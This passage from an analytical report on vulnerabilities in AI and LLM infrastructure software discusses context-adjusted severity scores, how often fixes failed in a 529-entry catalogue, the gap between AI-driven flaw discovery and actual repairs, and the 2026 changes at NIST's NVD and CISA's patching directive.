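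| Shared cluster open to the internet | High importance | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 |

The laptop's score falls from critical to medium, so an operator who sorted repairs by the published score would give it too much attention. The shared cluster would get too little. Marking it as highly important barely changes the impact, because the published score was already almost at the limit. A cluster with a thousand GPUs and a whole company's access keys can't score higher than a single exposed server with nothing valuable on it.

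The adjusted scores are better, but they require details about each installation, and collecting those details can take much longer than calculating the scores. A security team may not know whether a researcher's laptop runs Ray, which addresses it accepts connections from, or which keys are stored there.

### How well repairs worked

Wang and colleagues examined repairs in the first version of their 529-entry catalogue, published as *SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). For each flaw, they read the report, any linked code changes and the developers' discussion, then recorded whether a fix existed, how it worked, and whether the flaw or a similar one appeared again.

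The paper reports fixes for 300 of the vulnerabilities (56.7%). Of these fixes, 24 (about 8%) were ineffective, and 34 vulnerabilities recurred as a result. The paper attributes repeated flaws partly to incomplete repairs and inadequate testing, and gives examples from the experiment tracker MLflow and the LlamaIndex library.

| Status in the catalogue | Vulnerabilities | Share of 529 |
|---|---|---|
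| Fix available, with no known failure | 276 | 52% |
| Fix available but ineffective | 24 | 5% |
| No available fix | 229 | 43% |

Only about half of the catalogued flaws therefore had a fix that was known to work. Missing fixes were a much larger problem than failed ones, although some of the 229 unfixed flaws may have been fixed later, and others may have been behaviour that developers chose not to change, like Ray's missing login.

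The 8% figure is probably too low. A repair counts as ineffective only if someone retests it and reports the failure, and there was little time to find failures in the newest fixes because the data ended in October 2024. SGLang's incomplete repairs for ShadowMQ were discovered only because outside researchers rechecked them. But bug bounty hunters have an incentive to look for ways around recent fixes, so failures in this catalogue may be better documented than those elsewhere.

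Repairs can also break working features. Wang and colleagues set out to examine such side effects, but their paper gives no figures for them, so it can't show how often a security fix caused an outage, slowed a model or changed its results. An operator would want this information when deciding how quickly to install an update.

### Does cheap discovery solve the problem?

AI tools have made flaws much easier to find. By mid-November, public records for 2026 contained over 100,000 vulnerabilities, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

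If searching is cheap, a growing toolchain may be easier to analyse than the 2024 agenda suggested. Developers could run an AI auditor on every new release and repeat the search whenever a related project disclosed a flaw. INFRASCOPE has already found previously unknown flaws in toolchain projects this way. Dong and colleagues found that 428 of their 688 AI infrastructure projects had new code in March 2026, so most had an active developer at the time who could receive the results.

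The record of repairs is much less encouraging. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the model Claude Mythos Preview to help secure their software. VulnCheck later reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of AI-discovered flaws and found 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

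That means about 4% of the 5,083 flaws had a recorded fix. The final repair rate may be higher, because some reports may have been recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without updating the ledger. A better measure would be the share fixed within, say, 90 days of each report. Neither the ledger nor the count of 100,000 is specific to LLM toolchains, so they apply to them only by analogy. The INFRASCOPE results are specific to LLM toolchains but include only a few confirmed flaws.

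Part of the work between discovery and repair is sorting reports. Dong and colleagues started with 597 records of AI infrastructure flaws, removed duplicates by hand and ended with 251 vulnerabilities, an average of about 2.4 records per flaw. If many people point similar AI auditors at the same popular projects, duplicates will probably increase. An AI tool could merge the obvious ones, but maintainers would still have to decide whether two reports with different causes needed one repair or two.

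Better discovery tools might not settle the dispute over Ray's missing login. Nobody needed an advanced tool to find the problem, because the documentation already stated that Ray left security to the surrounding network. An AI auditor would probably report it quickly, but Anyscale and the researchers could then have the same argument. Most of INFRASCOPE's false alarms also involved disagreements over who should be allowed to do what.

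AI can help with some of these decisions. It could check whether an operator's settings expose the dashboard, draft a patch and test it on several versions. This seems most promising for flaws where the correct behaviour is obvious, such as path traversal, and less promising where a repair creates work for users. According to Oligo, Anyscale postponed adding authentication partly because it might break existing systems. A model could write the login code, but users would still have to update every script that connected without logging in.

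In the catalogue by Wang and colleagues, 8% of fixes failed. At that rate, about 390 of the 4,866 outstanding flaws would still need attention after maintainers had patched them all. The rate comes from different software and may not apply here, but it is a reason to count verified repairs instead of released patches.

VulnCheck found that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so most newly found flaws don't need emergency treatment. But if the total number of recorded flaws has doubled while that share has stayed the same, the number of exploited flaws has doubled too, and defenders have to identify them before they know which ones attackers will choose.

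### New rules for databases and deadlines

NIST, the US standards institute that runs the public vulnerability database NVD, used to try to analyse every CVE and add details such as severity scores. In April 2026, it announced that it would concentrate on the riskiest ones. NIST computer scientist Harold Booth explained that reports kept increasing and "our ability to keep up is just not there", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

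The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST moved most of the unprocessed entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", though users can email to request an analysis. NIST will also no longer routinely add its own severity score if the organisation that issued the CVE has already supplied one. It will reanalyse a changed entry only if the change materially affects the details NIST adds.

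These are sensible ways to save time, but they leave fewer opportunities to catch a mistake. CVE-2024-5480 had the maximum severity score until its issuer withdrew the entry. Under the new rules, NIST wouldn't normally give a second opinion on such a score. A missing analysis can also cause scanners to miss a real flaw, because they need accurate product names and versions to match it to an installed component. An LLM toolchain with many small projects probably contains some whose flaws are too obscure for NIST to prioritise.

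On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which changes the repair deadlines for US federal agencies and tells them to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and defer less urgent ones. According to Automox, a company that sells patching software, agencies previously had 15 days to fix flaws in internet-facing systems and about two weeks to fix those on the list of exploited flaws. The directive also ended the requirement to use CVSS scores to set priorities.

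According to the security company Tenable, agencies must now consider four factors:

- whether the affected system is exposed
- whether there is evidence of exploitation
- whether attackers can automate the attack
- how much control a successful attack gives them

For the most dangerous combinations, agencies must fix the flaw within three days and check for signs of intrusion. They can sometimes leave low-risk flaws until the system's next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Ray on an isolated laptop can therefore have a different deadline from Ray on an exposed cluster, even though the flaw has the same published score in both places. The intrusion check would also help in cases like the compromised LiteLLM gateway, where a patch alone wouldn't have shut the attacker out.

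The method depends on current information. In MITRE's record for the missing login in Ray, the exploitation field of CISA's assessment, dated 29 March 2024, lists only a proof of concept. Oligo had reported real attacks that same month, but the assessment had not changed when MITRE updated the record in December 2025. An agency that relied on this field alone would underestimate the danger.

CISA's reasons for the directive support the view that repair is becoming the bottleneck. CyberScoop quotes CISA officials as saying that AI is greatly speeding up the discovery of flaws and that "defenders are already struggling to keep up". The directive is mandatory only for federal agencies, though CISA encourages companies to follow it. CISA gave agencies 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new timelines, so it is too early to know whether they can repair systems that quickly.
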